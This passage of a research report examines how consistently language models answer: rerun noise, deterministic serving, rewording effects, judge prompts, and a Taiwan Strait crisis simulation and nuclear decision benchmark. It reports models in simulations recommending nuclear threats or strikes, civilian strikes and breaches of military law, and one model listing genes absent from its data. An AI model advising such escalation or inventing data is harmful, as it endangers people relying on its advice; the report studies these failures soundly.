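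| Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o | Ten reruns on a hosted service | 100 college maths questions | 100% | 50% |

Some of the gap is due to method. Answers have more chances to differ across ten runs than across two or three, and Atil and colleagues warn that their program for extracting answers relied on many hard-coded rules. In the caching study, an overly strict extraction rule made flips look about four times as common as they were. The first scoring program accepted only the answer format the prompt had asked for, and it marked 13 to 37 per cent of responses wrong for their formatting alone.

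Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. The models in the first three rows got at least 90 per cent of the school problems right, so few answers were borderline, and Atil and colleagues found that models were more consistent on tasks they did well. People tend to want a decision aid for harder questions than these, so a change of verdict in 1 to 3 per cent of cases is better treated as the rate for easy questions than as a typical rate.

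Flips can also cancel out. In the caching test, 12 of the 500 problems flipped, nine from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The total rose from 453 correct to 459, a difference that chance could easily produce. Such changes hardly affect the reliability figure, but for a person with one of those 12 cases, the answer depended on what the server had stored.

Temperature zero is also unavailable on many of the models that people now use. These include the Claude and GPT-5 models mentioned earlier, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some models enforce a default temperature whenever reasoning is switched on. With these models, random sampling adds to the variation caused by serving. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success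 rate was close to 96 per cent each time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

Larger models seem to answer more consistently even when the temperature is above zero. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question in a general-knowledge test ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 50 per cent of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 94 per cent. At 0.3, the figures were 79 and 98 per cent.

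### What deterministic serving costs and gives

A provider that wants repeatable answers can remove the effects of traffic and caching. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference deterministic if, with the model and deployment fixed, requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices produce identical scores at every position, whatever else the server is doing. Such a server can exactly repeat even an answer sampled at a temperature above zero if it keeps the seed, the starting number that determines its random draws. Xin and colleagues exactly reproduced 512 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 from each of three models.

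The slowdown from deterministic inference has shrunk quickly and is no longer a strong objection for an organisation that runs its own model. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 42 to 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers that normally took 26. In January 2026 *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing determinism could force a whole batch onto slower kernels and cut output by 56 per cent, and suggested that this might be why people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification. In November, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, still took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, because it keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches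 to a fixed size, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant methods.

Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider for repeatable output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated when it was sent the single letter "x" over two weeks. The paper points to batching and the likelihood that successive requests go to different GPUs.

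The guarantee can also be narrower than the name suggests. Qin and colleagues tested four versions of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four reproduced every score exactly. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches when the researchers varied the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, or the reuse of stored computation. Many of these mismatches may be too small to change a word, but they are a reason for buyers to test the guarantee on the model they will use. Xin and colleagues promise matching outputs only within one fixed deployment, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of hardware.

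The main benefit of deterministic serving is for audit and replay. A saved answer is enough to show what an operator saw, but replay can help establish whether the aid would have made the same recommendation without a particular report. With ordinary serving, an investigator who deletes the report and gets a different recommendation would have to run both versions many times to tell whether the deletion or the server's traffic was responsible. For replay, an organisation must also save the documents, tool results and other material that went into the prompt because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a database or a web page from changing.

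### What a frozen answer hides

Repeatability does not make an answer right, as Qin and colleagues say of their own definition. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, at a temperature of 0.3, gave consistent but wrong answers to 18 per cent of all questions, and these were nearly all of its errors. An aid that would be right in 80 of 100 ordinary runs on a case gives only one answer for a given prompt and seed under deterministic serving. If that answer is wrong, everyone who sends the same request gets the same wrong answer, and asking again does not reveal the error.

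In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a language model to give one answer per prompt hides how uncertain it is. They add that it hides rare failures, including dangerous ones that appear only when testers sample many answers. They prefer stable probabilities and stable meaning to output that is identical bit for bit.

The results from Pinhanez and colleagues give this some support. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 73 per cent of the time when its answers were consistent at a temperature of 0.3, and 86 per cent when they were consistent at 1.0, where runs vary more. Agreement between varied runs was thus a useful sign of accuracy for the small model. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 81 and 83 per cent, so lowering the temperature lost little information. Most of its errors were ones that repetition does not reveal.

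The argument is strong against testing an aid with one run per case at temperature zero, but weaker against deterministic serving, because testers can still draw as many answers as they like by changing the seed, and can replay any of them. The variation that deterministic serving removes is also a poor guide to uncertainty, because its size depends on server traffic and cached computation as well as on the model's confidence. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how susceptible an answer is to this variation. This would take less computation than rerunning the prompt, but they have not tested it as a warning to users.

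Deterministic serving does not reduce prompt sensitivity either, which limits what an investigator can learn from replay. If deleting a report changes the recommendation, the investigator knows that the deletion caused the change, but rewording the report without altering its meaning might also have changed the recommendation.

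## The same questions reworded for 13 models

To find out how often rewording alone changes an answer, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put about 2,800 questions to 13 models, each in its original wording and in several paraphrases. (The similarly titled caching study in the previous section is a separate work.)

The questions came from four public test sets: SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (989 school maths word problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder ones). Four of the models were OpenAI's, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The other nine were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All 13 answered in free text at temperature zero. For the maths sets, the researchers compared the final values, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.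 For the factual sets, four language models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80 per cent of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that the two versions asked for the same thing, and a smaller model checked that each implied the other.

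Five people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4 per cent of the GSM8K pairs, so perhaps one in 13 school maths paraphrases changed the problem. All 13 models did worse on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points, and the strong models lost about as much as the weak ones. Faulty paraphrases probably contributed to the drop, since any model would do worse on a word problem that is missing a number.

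### Flips that cancel

A model's average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within five points of its accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues compared the majority result across wordings of each question with the result on the original. The two differed most often for Qwen-3-0.6B on MATH-500, where 30 of 129 questions (23 per cent) changed between right and wrong. In up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets, a model earned at least two different labels.

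Small models produced these extremes. For GPT-4.1, 8 to 30 per cent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results, depending on the test set. On the two factual test sets, a change from a wrong answer to no answer also counts as a conflict, so their rates overstate the number of flips.

GPT-4o's results on MATH-500 show how flips can cancel out in an average. It got 114 of 144 questions (79.2 per cent) right in the original wording, and its majority results were also right on 114. But seven of the original 114 had become wrong and seven of the other 30 had become right, so nearly 10 per cent of the questions had flipped without changing the reliability figure.

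Faulty paraphrases may cause some flips. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, agreement with the human reviewers rose to about 98 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent, while Qwen-3-0.6B's rose from 17.7 to 18.8 per cent. Loose paraphrasing may therefore explain a good part of the small instability of strong models on easy maths, but it explains little of the large instability of weak ones.

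### Right on one wording, on average and on all of them

Faghih and colleagues describe this instability with three kinds of accuracy. Accuracy on at least one wording is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one or more wordings. Average accuracy is the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly, averaged over all questions. Accuracy on all wordings is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording. The table gives results for TruthfulQA.

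| Model | Original wording | At least one wording | Average | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 69.0% | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 35.7% | 63.0% | 38.6% | 16.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 61.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3-32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 was right on every wording for 58.5 per cent of the questions and on none for 14.3 per cent. For the other 27 per cent, it was right on some wordings and wrong on others. Aid A, one of the two invented aids in the first section, would score 80 per cent in each of the last three columns. Aid B would be right on at least one of eight wordings for almost every question, but on all eight for only 17 per cent, if its results were independent. GPT-4.1 is between the two aids and closer to Aid A.

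The gap between the second and last columns depends on how many wordings are tested, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to succeed or fail at least once. Gaps are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of wordings. Faghih and colleagues treat success on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge, since a lucky guess is unlikely in free text. This reasoning is less convincing for questions with only two or three plausible answers. Success on one wording is also not much use to an operator, who does not know which wording will work.

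### Why wording can change an answer

A paraphrase changes the model's token scores, but whether it also changes the answer depends on how far ahead the leading answer was. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study that edited surface cues in physics problems, treats a problem as sensitive if an edit lowers the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability by 0.5 or more. A drop of 0.5 multiplies the probability by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. With two possible answers, a right answer at 95 per cent would fall to 58 per cent, and the model would still choose it at temperature zero. A right answer at 70 per cent would fall to 42 per cent, and the model would choose the wrong one. A test that records only right and wrong would count the second case as a flip and miss the first, although both shifts are the same size on the logarithmic scale.

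Some features of wording push answers in a consistent direction. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models' own figures ranked the pairs correctly more often than their direct answers did. For every model, the strongest superficial influence on the direct answers was the order in which the question named the two items. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. The models also tended to pick the more famous item. Larger models relied more on their own figures, and so did models of every size when they wrote out their reasoning.

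A paraphrase that reverses the order of two options can therefore change the answer without changing the information the model has stored about either. Faghih and colleagues similarly suggest that different wordings trigger different associations and different routes to the same stored fact, but they did not test this. Their results on reasoning fit this explanation fairly well. Reasoning cut the mismatch rate of Qwen-3-8B on TruthfulQA from 15.7 to 8.0 per cent. On SimpleQA, where most questions require recall and little reasoning, it raised the rate for Qwen-3-32B from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent.

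### Separating wording from rerun noise

Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so they attribute the changes to wording. But hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, and the four OpenAI models ran on the company's servers. The study reports no repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K was 3.1 per cent, not much more than the share of school maths answers that changed with server load alone in Xin and colleagues' tests. The two measures differ, but some of that 3.1 per cent may not be due to wording. The 23 per cent for Qwen-3-0.6B is harder to explain as noise because Faghih's team ran the open models on their own machines, although batching can cause some variation there too.

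The missing control is to send the original prompt as many times as there are paraphrases, under the same conditions, and measure how much more the answers vary when the wording changes. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a version of this control on 25 models acting as judges of other texts. Each judge received each of 880 items four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether the same statement was "accurate". The table gives some of the results for this task.

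| Judge | Same verdict on the same prompt | Same verdict after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 9.6 per cent of its verdicts when the prompt was reworded, against 4.4 per cent for Claude Haiku, but most of DeepSeek's changes also occur when the prompt stays the same, so its figure overstates its sensitivity to wording. Averaged over judges, rewording reduced agreement on this task by 5.7 points beyond rerun noise. The reduction was 4.5 points when judges chose the better of two responses, 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Much of the last figure is due to the five-point scale, which gives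 a verdict more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the reduction fell to 7.4 points.

Subtracting rerun noise can also hide prompt sensitivity. Suppose a judge says yes with probability p under one wording and q under another. With only two possible verdicts, the expected loss of agreement beyond rerun noise works out as

loss = (p − q)²

The loss on an item is 1 if a rewording moves a perfectly consistent judge from always yes to always no, but only 0.04 if it moves a noisy judge from 60 per cent yes to 40 per cent yes, even though the usual verdict reverses in both cases. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about any judge on a task where it agrees with itself less than 90 per cent of the time. A judge's consistency also depends on how it is run. Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating on 99.8 per cent of repeats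 when called directly, but on only 68.4 per cent when it ran inside an agent program that sent items in batches of 50.

Other researchers use similar controls. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) sent each of 50 shopping prompts 30 times to GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, and found that recommendations varied more across paraphrases than across reruns. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds a step for testing whether a particular fact matters to a model. Changing the fact should have a larger effect than either harmless rewording or rerun noise.

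### Newer models and a gene-selection task

The 13 models in the study by Faghih and colleagues all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Larger models and reasoning models were generally more stable, so the study's rates probably overstate the problem for current leading models on the same questions. Results for newer judges indicate that the problem persists. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Under three rewordings of the instructions, 84 to 89 per cent of 1,000 labels matched the originals.

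The clearest contrast between repeating a prompt and rewording it comes from a gene-selection task. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to select genes from a table of statistics on how active various genes were under two conditions. Riasat ran each prompt ten times, and each model's selections were nearly identical across runs. Riasat then compared the results of two similar prompts that each asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. The index was 1.00 for Claude (all 20 genes shared), 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 shared) and 0.08 for Gemini (three shared).

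An analyst who checked Gemini by running one prompt ten times would have found it perfectly dependable. But the difference between prompts cannot be attributed to wording alone. As Riasat acknowledges, one prompt put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, and a competent human analyst might also have chosen different genes. The prompts were similar but not equivalent. Claude's perfect overlap is not a reason to trust it either, because on another prompt in the study it consistently listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table. The study also used only one dataset.

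### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changes in formatting alone could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from rigid scoring. Some tests compare only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignore its written answer. Others mark an answer wrong if it doesn't contain a fixed pattern.

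Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation was half a point. This is strong evidence that a large swing in a benchmark score may reflect how the answers were scored.

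*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the same view, but less convincingly. The researchers reworded only the correct option in multiple-choice questions and used whichever paraphrase scored highest. This raised the accuracy of three small models by about 8 to 14 per cent, but the method was almost bound to raise it.

Rigid scoring cannot account for most of what Faghih and colleagues found, because their judges read whole answers on the factual sets and their maths scoring accepted different forms of the same number. Many answers also changed in the study by Hua and colleagues, where human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates matter little. Answers to the other 27 per cent changed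 between right and wrong at least once, and on a set of very hard science questions that share was 48 per cent. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, because average accuracy barely moves when the scoring is sound, while a substantial minority of individual answers do change.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a language model used to mark the answers is also sensitive to its own instructions. Nobody seems to have found a style of instruction that avoids this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb, and none consistently raised agreement between models.

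Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a second piece of opposing evidence in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They asked models what to deal with first in minor emergencies, such as when a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both getting wet. Another model reworded the 285 prompts, and 262 rewordings passed checks by two further models. Four models answered each version four times. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the person or animal first in 14.7 per cent of answers to the original prompts and 11.7 per cent of answers to the reworded ones. The changes for GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 were smaller. Jev 1.13 fell from 78.6 to 73.0 per cent, with a confidence interval for the change from −22 to +10 points. None of the changes was statistically reliable.

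This is good evidence that careful rewording did not push three of the models strongly in one direction, but the interval for Jev is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The test also compares only averages, and GPT-4o's results on MATH-500 show that an average can stay exactly the same while 14 answers flip. The models also varied a great deal on unchanged prompts. On more than a third of the prompts in the full set, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each switched between the two choices at least once in four runs. The prompts have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether rewording made the advice worse.

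### Voting across wordings

Faghih and colleagues found that asking a question in several ways and taking the majority answer, an obvious remedy for sensitivity to wording, usually lowered accuracy. Compared with the original wording, voting lowered accuracy in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and test set, raised it in eight and made no difference in five. The original wordings may have an advantage, since people wrote them carefully, models may have seen them in training, and some paraphrases were faulty.

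For an operator who might use any of the wordings, it is fairer to compare voting with average accuracy over the paraphrases. On GSM8K, voting beat that average by 2 to 5 points for every model, probably in part because faulty paraphrases were outvoted. On TruthfulQA, it helped all eight models whose average accuracy was above 40 per cent, by at most 2.3 points, and hurt all five below. This roughly fits the rule in the first section that voting helps only on cases where an aid is right more often than not.

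Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own paraphrases of a question and then give a single answer with all of them in view. On SimpleQA, this increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models, which they count as an improvement, but it also increased the share of wrong answers for the same six. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent correct and from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer far less often. When it did answer, its accuracy fell from 19 to 15 per cent. In a decision aid, the extra correct answers would not make up for the extra wrong ones.

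Disagreement between wordings may be more useful as a warning than as a set of votes. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's results conflicted across wordings for 23 per cent of the questions it had got right in the original wording and 54 per cent of those it had not. These rates imply that its original answer was right about 84 per cent of the time when the results were consistent and 57 per cent when they conflicted. In practice the signal would be somewhat different, because an operator would see the answers but not whether they were right. Checking for disagreement also requires several queries per case, and it gives no warning when the model is wrong in the same way under every wording.

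## Recommendations in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis

A language model's advice to a president on how to respond to a naval confrontation can't be marked right or wrong like its answer to a maths problem. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reported the first detailed measurement of how much a model's advice varies in that kind of situation. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All five are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current models.

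The scenario is adapted from a wargame that Lamparth, Corso and colleagues used in *Human vs. Machine* to compare language models with human experts. It is set in 2026, when China is holding large military exercises around Taiwan and the United States has sent two naval task forces. Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships. A US destroyer with a mechanical fault is trying to return to port, and the militia fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra security personnel. No casualties are reported, and the American commander does not return fire.

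Shrivastava and colleagues prompted each model to act as an adviser to the US president and write a paragraph of recommendations with a couple of sentences of reasoning. Earlier wargame studies had given models a list of actions to choose from, but here they could recommend anything. In each simulation, a model answered exactly the same prompt 20 times at the default temperature of 1. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model, for 400 answers each. They also tested two continuations in which an American destroyer has fired on the militia boats and killed fishermen. China calls for calm in one and moves to take control of Taiwan's airspace in the other.

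### Scoring the difference between two answers

To compare so many paragraphs automatically, Shrivastava and colleagues used a similarity measure from *BERTScore* (2019). A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The program matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, averages the similarities in both directions, and combines the two averages. After rescaling, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The inconsistency score for a simulation is

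inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of answers

Twenty answers make 190 pairs.

To interpret the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer the TruthfulQA questions and then alter its answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and reordering clauses or sentences produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the structure as similar as possible produced 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

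All five models' responses varied far more than synonyms or reordering would explain. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least. Every model varied less in the continuations, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models. Lowering the temperature to 0.2, tested only on the OpenAI models, reduced the variation, but the responses still differed more than texts with the same meaning would.

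The table summarises four published pairs of answers that illustrate what the numbers represent. The two answers in each pair came from the same model and prompt.

| Model | Score | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | Express regret, propose talks, keep forces where they are | The same, with orders to avoid further clashes unless threatened |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.39 | Contact China directly, seek a diplomatic solution, protect personnel | Contact China to request a ceasefire and talks, protect personnel |
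| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | Send more ships to ensure overwhelming force | Move the task force further away |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | Talk through the UN, withdraw the damaged destroyer, send no more personnel | Call a UN Security Council session, set up a hotline, spend $200 million on automated defences, allow non-lethal force |

GPT-4o mini's two answers conflict, since a task force cannot show overwhelming force and withdraw at the same time. GPT-4's pair scored almost the same, but a president could follow most of both answers. The GPT-3.5 Turbo pair scored higher than the average for a deliberate change of meaning, although the advice is nearly the same. Claude's pair reached the 0.25 cut-off, although the differences would hardly change policy. A high score therefore shows that two answers differ in content, but someone has to read them to find out whether they conflict.

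The measure can also miss a contradiction. "Send the second task force" and "Do not send the second task force" share nearly all their words. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which similarity scores of this kind stayed relatively high when a sentence was negated. The *BERTScore* paper reports that the measure has difficulty with factual errors and failed to match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres". Shrivastava and colleagues used a later underlying model that had been trained to recognise contradictions, which may reduce the problem.

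They also tried a stricter method that grouped two answers only if each implied the other. Nearly every answer ended up in its own group, because two paragraphs of advice rarely contain exactly the same information. Allowing one-way implication did not help.

### Rewording compared with asking again

In the paper's detailed results, temperature sampling at the default setting produces more inconsistency than rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. But the abstract states that, for most models, rewording can produce more inconsistency than temperature sampling does, and people who cite the study may repeat this claim.

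Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternative wordings of each bullet point in the scenario, then made 20 prompts by randomly choosing one of the three versions of each point. The four OpenAI models answered each prompt once at temperature zero. For every model, the answers varied significantly less than answers to the unchanged prompt at a temperature of 1. They varied about as much as answers to the unchanged prompt at 0.2, except for GPT-4, whose answers varied less. Some of this variation may not be due to wording, because hosted models can vary even at temperature zero and the researchers did not repeat the unchanged prompt at that setting.

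A second set of 20 prompts varied much more. It combined five crises (including a dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cypriot waters), two countries to advise, and two roles for the model, an adviser or an automated decision-maker whose orders would be final. These prompts produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, or about 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore the only model for which these larger changes clearly produced more inconsistency than resampling at the default temperature. The prompts are also a poor test of prompt sensitivity, because the right advice may differ between countries such as Greece and the United States.

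### When no answer is uniquely correct

None of these scores measures reliability. Reliability, the case-level success rate and the number of flips are all undefined if no single recommendation is correct. Researchers can still measure how often an aid agrees with itself, but disagreement is much harder to interpret.

Some of the varying recommendations may be bad, in which case the variation is a sign of error. Or several options may be about equally good, and the model picks one more or less at random. Variety can even be useful, because military planners normally develop several courses of action for a commander to compare. An aid that produced the same one every time would help little with this.

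How the organisation uses the answers therefore matters as much as the answers. A planning staff that asks for 20 options and compares them can benefit from variety, but a president who receives one paragraph sees only the answer the software happened to produce. Even variation between good options can do harm when actions have to fit together. Reinforcing the task force and withdrawing it might both be reasonable, but ordering one on Monday and the other on Tuesday could be worse than either. Two offices of the same government could also ask the same question, get different answers and prepare for incompatible policies.

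A further experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues gives some indication of how much of the variation was a change of priorities. They asked the models to rank 19 actions, from sharing intelligence with Taiwan to a full nuclear attack. The score here was based on Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, and works out as

ranking inconsistency = (1 − τ) / 2 = share of pairs of actions that the two rankings put in opposite order

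GPT-4, which varied most in free text, was among the most consistent models at ranking, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent. One explanation is that GPT-4's priorities were fairly stable but it wrote about a different selection of them each time. The ranking task may also have been easier, because the prompt listed the actions roughly from mildest to most violent and a model could be consistent by staying close to that order. The score gives equal weight to each of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 actions. Swapping the two kinds of nuclear attack at the bottom of the list therefore counts as much as swapping the top two recommendations, although a president would probably act only on the top few.

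### What can be scored instead

Some parts of a recommendation have right answers. Nobody reported casualties when the militia fired on the helicopter, so a recommendation to retaliate for the deaths of its crew would be wrong, whatever its strategic merits. A tester could check such factual claims over repeated runs and calculate how often the model gets each one right.

Legal rules allow a similar count. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with experts in military law marking the constraints that applied. Their compliance score is

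compliance = compliant decisions / occasions on which a legal constraint applied

Models are scored separately on how often they name the relevant constraint, and the rubric for tactical quality covers choice of target, resources, timing and protection of one's own forces. Small models designed to run on portable hardware broke the rules in nearly 70 per cent of cases.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) accepts that strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer and counts strikes on civilian targets instead. In 90 simulated crises, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Counts like these can give a limited measure of reliability, the share of recommendations that break no rule. But an aid could score 100 per cent on this measure and still alternate between reinforcing the task force and withdrawing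 it, because both are lawful.

Testers can also check whether advice changes with the facts. An aid that recommends talks in every situation is consistent but not very useful. One way to assess human judges on tasks without right answers, such as marking essays, is to divide how much their judgments vary between different cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated. A good judge has a high ratio.

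In *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), GPT-4o mini rated its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100 in 640 versions of five scenarios, 100 times each. High domestic support raised the score by 23 to 30 points, depending on the scenario, and a high probability of victory raised it by 20 to 25. High civilian deaths lowered it by much less. The same two factors mostly had the largest effects on other models of the time, but average willingness ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such an experiment can show which factors drive a model's advice, but people still have to decide whether those are the right priorities.

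### Newer models and nuclear decisions

Answers can also be scored by escalation level, as in the largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models at a temperature of 1. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences to some prompts, which produced 9,514 prompts in total. Each model answered every prompt five times.

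Half the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. The options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The table gives the results for these prompts.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
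| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Complete agreement over five runs is a demanding standard. If a model gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, and the runs were independent, all five answers would match only 44 per cent of the time. In the study, at least four of the five answers matched on 67 per cent of the prompts. The researchers also shuffled the options each time, so the runs were not exact repeats, although the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the escalation scenarios. The second column is harder to discount, because it shows that on almost a quarter of prompts, whether the advice included a nuclear threat or strike depended on the run.

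Consistency varied with the subject as well. When the question was whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, all five answers matched on 99 per cent of prompts, nearly always against doing so. These results also show how a standard measure of agreement can mislead. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed with the amount expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

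An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek's alpha on these questions was 0.00, although its five answers matched on practically every prompt. Almost all its answers were the same across prompts, so chance alone would produce hardly any disagreement, and a few different answers were enough to bring alpha down to zero.

A model could be consistent on escalation without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent, and it chose "no escalation" most often, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often (1.9 per cent of answers). DeepSeek was one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often, but 78 per cent of those answers came from prompts that it also answered with non-nuclear options. An evaluator who asked each question once would mistake much of this instability for a fixed tendency to escalate.

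Changing the country being advised had a larger effect than adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. Both changes alter the meaning of the prompt, and Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies. The pattern may not be general. On an earlier set of foreign-policy questions, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), older models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

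The multiple-choice format may account for some of the variation. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The normal list does not include talks backed by the threat of force, for example, so a model that would recommend that combination might choose talks in one run and the threat in another. The study also has no human baseline. Experts disagree on such questions, and nobody has established how often one expert would change their own answer, so there is no agreed point at which a model is too inconsistent.

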